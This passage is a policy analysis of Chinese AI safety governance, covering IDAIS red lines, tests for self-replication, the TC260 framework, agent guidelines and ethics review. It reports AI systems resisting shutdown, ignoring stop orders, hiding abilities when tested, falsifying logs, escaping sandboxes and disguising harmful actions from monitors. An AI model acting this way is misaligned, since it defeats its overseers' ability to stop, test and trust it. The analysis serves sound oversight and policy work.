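- AI must not bypass or mislead human oversight.
- AI must not help anyone carry out mass actions that could endanger society, such as mass surveillance or manipulation, without people's consent.
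- AI must not change the operating rules of infrastructure or environmental systems unless human operators authorise it.
- AI must not independently research technologies that pose substantial risks to humanity or lack clear benefits for it.

Zeng and colleagues admit that each line needs more work. Oversight applies to "critical decisions", a term that still needs a definition. The second line needs exceptions because a society may approve some mass actions through democratic processes or individual consent. An AI could also gain undue influence through social media while obeying all formal internet rules. The ban on mass surveillance is striking in a paper from Beijing, but it is not applied to any particular government.

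The new list explains the purpose of red lines better, but the Beijing list would be easier to enforce. An inspector can check whether a program has copied itself, but people could argue for years about whether a technology benefits humanity. The new list also has gaps. Zeng and his co-authors place self-replication and weapons under the fourth line, but a program that copies itself to a rented server isn't doing research, and a chatbot that answers a terrorist's questions isn't working independently. The other lines might cover these cases, but only if a regulator interpreted them broadly. The framework also deliberately excludes some disasters, including a nuclear strike that one country launches out of fear of another's AI.

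### What developers would have to prove

The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, dealt with how developers could show that a model stays within the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) introduced early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a line. A model below these thresholds would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a "safety case" to its own country's authorities. A safety case, which engineers in other dangerous industries already write, is a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that a design is safe.

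The Venice group explained that tests alone give only a rough understanding of a model. A test shows how a model behaved in situations the testers thought of, while a safety case has to show why it will also behave acceptably in others. Nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for a very capable model. Yao made a similar point in July 2025, saying that advanced AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms (Jin, 2025, *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*).

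Independent auditors would have access to a developer's staff, systems and records. For models above an early-warning threshold, a government could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trains the model further or deploys it. Monitoring would continue after release, and software could shut a model down if someone ran it in conditions that the safety case did not cover. An international body would get countries to adopt minimum measures, such as registration and incident reporting, and would eventually help verify that they comply. Each country would keep authority over individual models.

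The statement from the fourth meeting, held in Shanghai in July 2025, was more urgent. Earlier statements had described loss of control mostly as a future danger, but the Shanghai signatories wrote that some current systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control. According to IDAIS, they called for mandatory safety evaluations, attempts by testers to provoke dangerous behaviour, and monitoring before and after release. They also wanted an international body to coordinate standards and verification for global red lines, and research into systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that much of this echoed the earlier statements. The signatories included Xue, Fu Ying, Yao and Wei Kai, who heads the AI institute of a government-affiliated think tank, but not Zeng.

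### How a regulator could enforce the ban on self-replication

Self-copying is one of the easier red lines to test, because a copy either runs or doesn't. To copy itself without help, a model has to get its own parameters, find a computer that can run them, start the copy, and keep it running when someone tries to remove it. A regulator could build an isolated network with fake cloud accounts and money, and measure how often the model completes each step and how often it completes all four. If the success rates for the four steps are 80, 50, 50 and 90 percent and the steps are independent, the model completes all four in 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 18 percent of attempts.

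Even a low success rate can be dangerous, because software can try many times. At 1 percent, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. If a model fails all 300 times, the regulator can be 95 percent confident only that its success rate is below about 1 percent, and a popular model may get millions of chances. A cautious regulator could therefore set the early-warning threshold at the first success on any of the harder steps, and the red line at the first complete copy.

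The result also depends on what testers ask the models to do. In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two open-weight models, from Meta and Alibaba, had already crossed this red line. Meta's model made a running copy of itself in 50 percent of trials and Alibaba's in 90 percent. But the researchers had given the models the necessary tools and told them to replicate, so people had approved the copying. The experiment showed that the models could copy themselves when nothing prevented it, but not that they could break out of a well-guarded data centre or would try to. Pan later signed the Shanghai statement.

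It is also unclear whether the ability to self-replicate should count as a breach if a system never uses it. The Beijing statement forbids systems that are "able" to copy themselves without approval, which could rule out any model that is good enough at running software. The World Economic Forum (2025) instead describes a red line against the act of unauthorised self-replication. A regulator could combine the two by letting a developer keep a model that has the ability, as long as strong barriers restrict the model's access to its own parameters.

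Under the Venice proposals, a model that passed the early-warning threshold would need an approved safety case before further training or release. If it made a complete copy of itself in the test network, the regulator could block its release and, on a strict reading of the Oxford statement, order the developer to shut it down. An unauthorised copy on the open internet would be an emergency. The developer would have to stop the original, and the authorities would have to trace the copies with the help of cloud companies and probably other governments. Venice's contingency plan for severe incidents would be useful, but governments would need to agree on it beforehand.

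### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025, three months after the Shanghai meeting, several of the same scientists went further and signed a short statement published by the Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark heads. It called for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Xue.

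The IDAIS statements would let developers build increasingly capable systems as long as they could prove them safe. The October statement would prohibit superintelligence for now, and the ban would stay in place if most people did not want the technology, even if every expert considered it safe.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that the statement was too vague to turn into policy. It sets no technical threshold for superintelligence and does not specify who would judge the scientific consensus or which countries' publics have to agree. Developers also may not recognise a superintelligence until they have trained one. Supporters can reply that a short declaration only has to set the goal, and that lawmakers could add registration and early-warning thresholds like those from IDAIS.

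A ban might also make its own first condition harder to meet if scientists can only learn to control very advanced AI by studying systems close to it. And if only some countries observed the ban, the others could continue. This is a strong argument against one country permanently stopping alone, but a weaker one against an agreement covering every country able to build superintelligence. Whether such an agreement could work depends largely on how well countries could check each other's compliance.

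### London's turn to cyberattacks and biology

The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, was mostly about terrorists, criminals and lone individuals using AI to attack computer systems or make pathogens. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the signatories warned that within a year people with minimal resources would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had before. They mentioned loss of control only briefly, as a later risk.

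The signatories proposed that governments and developers set thresholds for hacking ability that trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. Trusted defenders would get early access to repair weaknesses before others exploited them. The signatories wanted a "legal compact" for this, not just voluntary commitments. They stressed that delays matter most for open-weight models, because no one can take back a release. For biology, they asked for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other genetic material, and for regulators to get early access to potentially dangerous models.

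The London text does not mention red lines, but its evidence is relevant to two of them. The signatories reported that frontier systems could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. Controlled studies had also shown that AI helped people plan virology experiments substantially more than the internet alone did. Whether this crosses the Beijing lines on cyberattacks and weapons depends on what counts as "serious" losses or a "substantial" increase in ability. Nobody has the authority to decide this, so no shutdown or investigation followed.

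### Did governments listen?

The organisers believe that such meetings can influence policy. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) describes them as a promising way to reduce large-scale risks and draws lessons from earlier unofficial diplomacy. Fynn Heide went on to run the organisation that hosts IDAIS. After the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers. In the announcement of the Venice statement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, Zhang Ya-Qin said that many governments, including China's, had used the IDAIS statements as a reference for their policies and regulations, but he did not name a particular rule.

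The influence of the joint statements is easiest to see just outside government. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released a framework for managing severe risks that uses red lines and early-warning indicators, the two tools that the Beijing and Venice statements had combined. It covers self-replication, deception, cyberattacks and biological risks, and the laboratory tested 18 models against it. Some of the laboratory's researchers had signed the Venice statement. The framework is a guideline that developers are not required to follow.

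Official texts have taken up the milder demands. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China's World AI Conference released the same month, includes emergency response, sharing information about threats, and mutually recognised safety tests. The Venice group had asked for similar measures in all three areas. The scientists also wanted a third of research budgets to go to safety, but the plan only calls for more investment. Concordia AI points out that the central government did not issue the plan directly and that no agency has publicly taken responsibility for carrying it out.

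A year later, the chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) called for AI to remain "always" under human control and warned that frontier AI could threaten critical infrastructure. The warning resembles the one from London three months earlier. The intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand also warned of AI-powered cyberattacks within months, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Timeline Is Months, Not Years*.

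The call for human control of AI is older than IDAIS and already appeared in China's 2021 ethical norms. In July 2023, three months before the Oxford meeting, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that mankind must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments", a statement MIRI quotes. Xi's first known remarks on loss of control over AI in particular came in July 2026, but contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* doubt that Chinese leaders necessarily mean the same thing by loss of control as safety researchers do. An essay in the party's main theory journal the day before Xi's remarks suggested a wider concern with preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI.

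## Official guidance and company pledges on loss of control

China's main official text on AI escaping human control is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which companies do not have to follow. TC260, the standards committee, has published a new version every September since 2024 under the guidance of the CAC. Each version lists the risks of AI and suggests technical and administrative measures against them. The first version described loss of control as a future scenario, while the third cites reports that current models have resisted shutdown and broken out of test environments.

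### Three versions of the framework

Loss of control is the last risk listed in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), under "ethical risks", after discrimination and changes to the social order. The committee warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. The framework's two countermeasures for ethical risks would hardly stop such a system. One is to check training data and outputs for discrimination, and the other is to have emergency controls wherever government departments or critical infrastructure use AI. The guidelines for developers are general and include regular safety tests, trials in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and a way to return a commercial product to an earlier version.

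TC260's governance measures include a more ambitious proposal to register AI systems once their "computing and reasoning capacities" reach a certain threshold, similar to what the IDAIS scientists had suggested six months earlier. But TC260 did not specify the threshold, and the filing rules still cover only public services.

The second version, released in September 2025, added that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it started acquiring resources and copying itself, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). It also made "preventing loss of control" part of a governance principle. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points to new countermeasures, including circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.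 An appendix recommends that humans keep the final decision at critical stages.

A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when it does something forbidden, such as asking for access that its task doesn't require. One-click control lets a person stop it. In tests by Zeng's institute, GPT-5.2 carried on after every order to stop, so a button that only sends the model an instruction might not work. A safer button would shut down the model's computers or block its access to other systems, which is only possible while the operator still controls them.

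Version 2.0 also sorted AI risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the level depends on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Regulators need a scale like this if they want stricter rules for more dangerous systems. But considering how widely people use a system could mislead them, because a model that only a few engineers use inside a company might still be the most dangerous in the country.

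TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats several kinds of uncontrolled behaviour as current flaws in models. Its clause on models that "deviate from expectations" covers taking permissions and resources without authorisation, deceiving testers, hiding abilities and refusing users' instructions. A box beside it describes cases reported by the industry. Some models disabled a shutdown script and continued working. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse. In some cases a model broke out of its test environment and into real outside systems to improve its test score. The committee concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt a model and to trust safety test results.

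In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own development by improving itself, and that people may fail to predict or control where this leads. In the body, TC260 adds "human survival and development" to the interests that warrant timely action, and asks for research into common rules on catastrophic risks. In the principle on loss of control, it now calls for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, the same four elements Xi listed in the July speech quoted by MIRI.

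| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger | Future AI might copy itself and seize control | The same, possibly after a sudden leap in intelligence | Reports of current models resisting shutdown, deceiving testers and breaking out; possible runaway self-improvement |
| Principle on loss of control | None | "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" | The same principle, now with specific mention of AI agents |
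| Main measures | Tests, return to earlier versions, emergency controls in key sectors | Circuit breakers, one-click control, final decisions by humans | Repeated testing, with self-assessment, outside checks and official spot checks; a nine-page appendix on agents |
| Use of risk levels | Proposed, along with registration above a threshold | Five levels | Measures matched to the level of risk |
| Penalty for ignoring it | None | None | None |

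Version 3.0 places more emphasis on checking what companies do. Li Yangchun, of a state research academy that helped write it, told state television that companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would review and spot-check them. Much of this system does not exist yet. In the same broadcast, reported in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that China still lacked routine professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden back doors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards.

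### How guidance turns into obligation

Version 3.0 of the framework is not mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark when they oversee a company, according to Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, quoted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on the second version, describes the yearly updates as the CAC's way of keeping its influence over AI without rushing out new binding rules.

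Guidance can become binding most directly through standards. Version 1.0 asked for standards on labelling AI-generated content. Four months later, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out the framework. Sheehan and Singer report that some of the labelling standards were in force by October 2025. The labelling method is now mandatory, but the deep synthesis rules had already required labelling since January 2023. No ministry rule yet requires a circuit breaker, so a standard for one would have no existing legal requirement to build on.

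The CAC could also act through the filing process, by adding tests for self-replication or for obeying a stop order to the ones that companies already run before they launch a chatbot. Companies would have little choice but to run them, though the tests would not cover models that a company keeps in-house.

Large customers can also make a standard hard to avoid. If a state bank writes a TC260 standard into its tenders, every supplier that wants the contract has to follow it, even though the law hasn't changed. TC260's draft guide *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), on the safe use of AI, suggests how this might happen. Its listed drafters include the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the Agricultural Bank of China and data centres attached to the health, education and emergency management authorities, along with Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi and Ant Group, which could be selling to them. But a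 bank mostly wants to know whether a product will work safely in the bank, and has little reason to ask what the supplier's most advanced model can do in the laboratory.

Sector regulators could apply the framework's risk levels to hospitals, power grids or other fields they supervise. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a national standard on grading AI applications. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster than the United States would turn its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework into binding ones. The labelling case supports their prediction about speed, but labelling is easy to check, while checking that a model isn't hiding its abilities is an unsolved research problem.

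### Standards for AI agents

TC260's work on control has concentrated on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a browser or an email account. The committee recently set up a working group on AI safety and made agents one of its six AI safety priorities for 2026. In the spring it published a 90-page report on agents, which Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China summarises in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). The report maps 11 threats across an agent's ability to perceive, plan, remember and act. Most are everyday problems such as leaked data, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. But the report also recommends limits on how far an agent may act alone, and ways for people to intervene.

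The report proposes eight new standards, six of which would be developed first, over the next one to two years. The first on the list is a basic security framework, and others would cover testing, connections between agents, and groups of agents working together. If TC260 takes two years to develop them, agents will have changed a great deal by then.

More extreme risks have had a lower priority, at least at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a CAICT report that ranks risks by severity, likelihood and how mature the technology is. CAICT rated loss of control "medium-low priority" because it would be very severe but seemed unlikely in the near term, and recommended long-term monitoring. The ranking makes sense for a regulator with limited staff, but if officials wait until the technology is mature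 before they start on a standard, the standard will probably arrive too late. The cases TC260 collected for version 3.0 also suggest that some early forms of loss of control are no longer unlikely.

CAICT itself reported in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) that testing AI for safety was getting harder, and that industry urgently needed a comprehensive framework for action.

### The May 2026 guidelines

In May 2026 the CAC and other departments issued guidelines for AI agents. According to The Straits Times, developers are to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with poisoned data and manipulated algorithms. They also recommend that users keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

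Most of these are not strictly requirements, though the news report describes them that way. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, only laws, regulations and formal ministry rules can create penalties, so the CAC cannot fine a company merely for falling short of guidelines. The enforceable duties come from the laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information and, if the agent generates text or images for the public, from the 2023 measures on generative AI.

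Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files and ignores orders to stop. Regulators could punish the company if it had failed to protect personal data, but not merely because the agent lacked a reliable stop button. They could still bring up the missing button the next time the company asked them to accept a model, and most companies would probably fix the problem. The guidelines therefore have some force over companies that depend on the CAC's goodwill, but only if the CAC chooses to raise them.

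Research in China suggests that parts of the guidelines are achievable. A team at Tianjin University built a system called AIR that watches an agent as it works, contains any damage and writes a new rule to prevent a repeat. According to AI Safety in China, AIR detected and repaired more than 90 percent of incidents in the team's tests. But a monitor can only respond to incidents it recognises, and researchers at Fudan University found that stronger agents disguised bad actions as legitimate work, while weaker ones did harm through incompetence. Another Chinese team tested ten leading models in situations where only a harmful act would complete the task, and eight of them misbehaved more than 65 percent of the time. When agents faced possible shutdown, they sometimes falsified logs to keep running. The team designed the dilemmas to provoke misbehaviour, so the figures don't measure how often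 it happens in ordinary use.

### What Chinese companies have promised

China's leading developers have also made safety pledges. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance of China, an industry body closely linked to CAICT. They promised to set up safety teams, have testers attack their models to find serious threats, protect data and infrastructure, be open about what their models can and can't do, and support research on the safety of advanced systems. In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the alliance presented an updated version that added pledges on frontier risks and international cooperation.

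The promises resemble those that companies from several countries made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and neither set is enforceable. In Seoul, companies agreed to define risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The Chinese text of December 2024 has no such commitment to stop, which is an important gap. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had also signed in Seoul, so it had promised more than most of its Chinese competitors.

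The frontier risk framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, also released in July 2025, fills part of this gap by setting a response for each level of danger. A model in the green zone can go into normal use with monitoring. In the yellow zone, which begins at an early-warning indicator, the developer should strengthen safeguards and restrict deployment. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend its development or deployment. Under the framework, developers should also consider who might misuse a model and where it will run, as well as what it can do, since a model that can write attack code is more dangerous with open internet access than in a closed laboratory.

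When the laboratory applied this scheme to 18 Chinese and foreign models, none crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. Most were in the green zone for self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models were in the yellow zone. The self-replication result is hard to reconcile with the Fudan experiment of December 2024, whose researchers declared that red line crossed. The two teams used different tests and drew the line in different places, so whether a company passed could depend on which laboratory its regulator trusted.

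### What outside assessments found

Independent reviewers have given Chinese companies low grades, mostly because the companies publish so little. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, a panel of experts grades developers on evidence such as published risk assessments, safety plans and whistleblower protections. In the summer 2025 edition, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) scored 0.62 and DeepSeek 0.37, both an F, on a scale where an A is worth 4. In the winter 2025 edition, Zhipu rose to 1.12 and DeepSeek to 1.02, both a D, and Alibaba Cloud entered with 0.98, a D-minus. Anthropic came first with 2.67, a C-plus.

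The panel saw a divide between three American leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and everyone else, both American and Chinese. In the winter edition, Elon Musk's company xAI scored 1.17 and Meta 1.10, about the same as Z.ai. The institute acknowledged that its index rewards public disclosure and whistleblowing policies, which are less common in Chinese corporate culture, and that Chinese companies depend less on self-regulation because they already face binding rules. The point about binding rules is fair for chatbot content but less convincing for catastrophic risk, where those rules require very little.

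Testing the models directly avoids the problem of disclosure. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. An American agency has an interest in making a Chinese rival look bad, but in the tests by Zeng's institute in Beijing, DeepSeek's models also failed far more often on catastrophic risks than Claude Haiku 4.5.

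In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed the sandbox the institute was testing it in. American models have done similar things. In July, OpenAI agents that had escaped their controls broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Containment is therefore a problem for developers in both countries, and it matters even more for a model that its developer plans to give away.

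### Are open-weight models safer or more dangerous?

Many of China's best models are open-weight, so anyone can download and change them. Chinese developers argue that this helps defenders, because security teams can inspect a model, adapt it and run it on their own machines. Hugging Face, for example, said that it used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in at the company, after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. A closed model may refuse to analyse attack code because it cannot tell an investigator from a criminal, and an outside team can't easily change that.

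Openness also lets outsiders check a developer's claims. TC260 points out in version 3.0 that the makers of closed models design their safeguards alone, under rules that others can hardly audit. Researchers with the weights can test a model as often as they like and study its internal workings without the company's permission.

The same clause also gives the case against open models, which is that users can weaken or remove the safeguards and the developer can't repair every copy when someone finds a flaw. If a closed model helps people make pathogens, the company can block those requests the same day or withdraw the model. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version, but people who want to make a pathogen will keep the old copy. The circuit breakers in version 2.0 have the same weakness, since someone who runs a model on their own computer can delete them.

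TC260 warned in 2025 that open models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". The only technical measure it proposed then was better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others built on it, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. Version 3.0 goes further. According to the presenter of a state television interview republished in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), it sets out prohibited conduct in the download and use of open-source models. Such prohibitions may guide honest users but would do little against someone who already intends to commit a crime or who lives outside China.

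Releasing a model's weights openly is most useful while its dangers are modest, because many people can find flaws and each flaw can do only limited damage. The case for open release weakens once a single misuse could kill thousands of people, since later improvements can't undo those deaths. A developer could keep some of the benefits by first giving the weights to vetted security teams, then releasing them to everyone only if tests found no sign of the worst dangers. After the weights are published, neither the company nor the CAC can stop a dangerous model from spreading, so the lack of a compulsory test before release is a serious gap.

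### Should the pledges become compulsory?

The companies have already accepted much of what a law would require. They promised to test for serious threats and to be open about their models' limits, but a year later reviewers still found little public evidence of systematic risk assessment. Some companies may be testing in private, but neither the public nor, under existing rules, the CAC has a sure way to know. If the law required companies to report their results to the CAC, the regulator would know, and companies would not have to publish anything that might help attackers or competitors.

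A commitment can also become weaker when it is made mandatory. When the CAC and four other agencies wrote binding rules for AI companions, their draft required a human to take over in high-risk situations, such as when a user spoke of suicide. AI Safety in China reports that the final version requires only "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. Companies had a reasonable objection to the draft, since a service with millions of users would need a very large staff to take over conversations. Companies would also press to weaken a rule on loss of control, especially if it required them to delay profitable products.

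A better reason for caution about fixed pass marks is that test results can be unreliable. Two Chinese teams reached opposite conclusions about self-replication within eight months, and models can now recognise tests and hide what they can do. If passing a particular test made a model legally safe, companies would train their models to pass it, and officials might stop looking for other dangers.

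The record therefore supports making some of the pledges compulsory now. Developers of the most capable models should have to test for the dangers that TC260 already lists, give the results to a regulator before release and report serious incidents. Regulators could set pass marks as the tests improve and, in the meantime, delay a release if the results were alarming. China's filing system already provides most of what this requires, but extending it to models inside companies would need a law or a ministry rule. The closest existing check is the ethics review that MIIT and nine other bodies made compulsory for AI projects in April 2026.

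## Compulsory ethics review of AI projects

On 2 April 2026 MIIT and nine other government bodies published trial measures that require Chinese universities, research institutes and companies to submit risky AI projects to an ethics committee. The committee can approve a project, send it back for changes or refuse it, and can halt it later. The measures cover research and development, so they apply to models that a company trains and uses only in-house, which the filing rules do not cover. This makes them the closest thing in force to the mandatory framework that Zeng asked about in a 2023 survey. But the measures do not mention catastrophic risk or loss of control, and the developer usually sets up the committee that reviews its work.

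### From ethical norms to committees

The 2021 ethical norms from Xue Lan's expert committee set out six basic requirements for AI and 18 specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use it. But in its announcement, the Ministry of Science and Technology described them only as guidance.

Two years later, the ministry and nine other bodies created a compulsory ethics review procedure for science in general. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the text as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). The measures have been in force since December 2023 and cover research ranging from animal experiments to work on human embryos. They already required organisations to have an ethics committee if their AI research touched on sensitive ethical areas, and they named three kinds of AI project that outside experts must also review. The 2026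 measures keep these three kinds and rely on the 2023 text for much of the detail.

MIIT published a draft in August 2025. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) is an English translation of that draft. AI Safety in China describes the changes from the draft to the final text as minor, but one of them matters a great deal for catastrophic risk.

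| | Draft, August 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must set up a committee | Organisations with the "necessary prerequisites" | Organisations doing AI work, in line with the 2023 measures |
| Risks the applicant must assess | Those from intended use, misuse and abuse | Those from the expected application |
| Review criteria | Fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability, and the project's value and staff | The same subjects, with human well-being listed first and privacy added |
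| Outside service centres | May review projects | May also run the second, expert review, but not both reviews of one project |
| Laws named as a source of penalties | The law on scientific and technological progress | The same law, plus those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information |

The draft would have required a team building a model to speed up vaccine research to consider how someone might use the model to make a pathogen. The final text only requires the team to assess what could go wrong when people use the model as expected. A committee can still ask about misuse, because the 2023 measures let it request any other material it needs. MIIT's published explanation of the measures gives no reason for the change.

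The duty to set up a committee became firmer, but it still applies only where research touches on "sensitive" areas. The final text refers to the 2023 measures, which set this limit but do not define "sensitive".

### How a review works

Under the 2023 measures, a committee needs at least seven members, including men and women and some people from other organisations. The 2026 measures also require experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. An organisation without a capable committee must use a service centre, which a provincial or central authority sets up at an existing institution.

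The project head submits a plan, a risk assessment and a signed promise to follow ethical rules. According to the Chinese text of the measures, the plan must describe the funding, algorithms, data sources, test methods, expected products and intended users. The risk assessment must come with arrangements for monitoring, prevention and emergencies.

At least five committee members must attend the meeting. They consider whether the project benefits people enough to justify its risks, treats people fairly, is transparent about how it works, keeps records that make it possible to trace responsibility, and protects privacy. The criterion most relevant to loss of control is "controllability and trustworthiness". The committee considers whether the system can cope with open environments and extreme situations, whether users can control, guide and intervene in its basic operation, and whether the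 developer has plans for monitoring and emergencies.

The committee normally decides within 30 days of accepting an application. Under the 2023 measures, two-thirds of the members present must agree, so two opponents can block approval at a meeting of five. The applicant has three working days to appeal to the same committee. Two members can review a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life. In an emergency, the review should take no more than 72 hours.

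Three kinds of project then need a second review by outside experts:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications able to mobilise the public or steer opinion;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings that involve risks to safety or health.

Companies owned by the central government apply to the ministry that supervises them, and private companies apply to their province. The authority convenes a panel of at least five leading specialists in the field, along with experts in ethics and law. The panel should respond within 30 days. Approval again requires a two-thirds majority, this time of the whole panel.

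Projects can skip the second, expert review if they already go through filing or licensing for deepfakes, recommendation algorithms or generative AI, and if that procedure covers ethics. A chatbot could therefore avoid an expert review of its controllability by passing the CAC's content tests. MIIT presents the exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies. The measures do not require companies to submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, although Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) reports such a requirement.

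After approval, the committee reviews the project at least once a year, or every six months if it is on the expert list. The project leader must promptly report any change in the risks, and the committee can suspend or end the work. Projects on the list also go into a national register, with a progress report every year. A Chinese laboratory with a foreign partner must also pass any ethics review the partner's country requires, although few countries require one for AI.

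### Borrowed penalties

The measures set no fines and instead leave penalties to the four laws named in the final text. The 2023 measures list what counts as a violation, such as starting without approval, forging documents or going beyond what the committee approved. Committee members who abuse their position are also liable. Of the four laws, the one on scientific and technological progress deals most directly with research ethics. It lets the authorities take back public funding and temporarily bar offenders from state-funded projects, which is a serious threat to a university but less of one to a company with private investors.

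The Chinese text imposes compulsory duties, so the English report by state news agency Xinhua, *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), understates the document by calling it a "trial guideline". But MIIT issued it as a numbered joint document, not by the ministerial order that China uses for formal ministry rules. How severely officials can punish a breach therefore depends on whether one of the four laws covers it.

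The 2023 measures also make organisations primarily responsible for investigating their own violations. If the suspect is the organisation itself or the people who run it, a higher authority or the province investigates instead.

### How the rules would apply to an autonomous agent

Suppose a private company in Hangzhou wants to train an agent that can work for days without supervision, writing and running code and renting servers. The company plans to use the agent only in its own laboratory, so the CAC's filing rules do not apply.

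The company first has to judge whether the project could pose ethical risks, for example to public order or people's lives and health. If the head of the project decides that it couldn't, the project never reaches the committee and no authority learns of it. Skipping the review might be a violation, but officials would have to discover the project and then show that the company should have recognised the risk.

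If the company does apply, the committee should notice the problem when it considers controllability. A good committee would refuse approval until the company had built a way to cut off the agent's servers and payment accounts, but a weak one could accept a paragraph promising human supervision. The measures don't require anyone to test the agent before the committee votes.

The same committee decides whether outside experts review the project, because the 2023 measures let it determine which projects belong on the list. The agent is highly autonomous, but the list only covers autonomous systems for settings with risks to safety or health. An agent that sets insulin doses in a hospital would clearly qualify. The company could argue that an agent writing software in a laboratory does not, even though it might do far more damage if it escaped. If the committee put it on the list anyway, Zhejiang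 province would convene a panel, and the company could not lawfully proceed without its approval.

The committee also has to decide before the company knows what the agent will be able to do. Suppose that in the fourth month of training, the agent switches off its own activity log during a test. The head of the project must tell the committee, which can suspend the training. If the head does not, the committee may not review the project again until the sixth month, or the twelfth if the project is not on the list. An employee could report the company to the province, but the measures do not require the company to tell the government about the incident, even if the agent has copied itself to a server outside the company.

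People inside the company are therefore best placed to stop the agent. Officials could punish the company for training without approval, but they would probably find out too late to prevent an escape.

### Can a developer's own committee be independent?

The measures require organisations to give their committee staff, offices and money, and to ensure that it can work independently. But members may depend for their jobs on the company whose project they are judging. The 2023 measures call for some members from other organisations without setting a number, so a company could appoint two outsiders to a committee of seven. If all seven attended, the five insiders could approve any project without the outsiders' votes.

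Review by an institution's own committee is easier to defend for ordinary research than for projects that carry a catastrophic risk. Defenders can argue that hospitals have long reviewed medical research this way, and that people close to a project understand it better than a distant official would. The expert panel also provides a second opinion, and its members can't judge a project that their own committee has reviewed. But unlike patients in a medical trial, the people whom an escaped AI system might harm can't refuse to take part. A company that hopes to release a model before its competitors also has a strong reason to appoint agreeable committee members.

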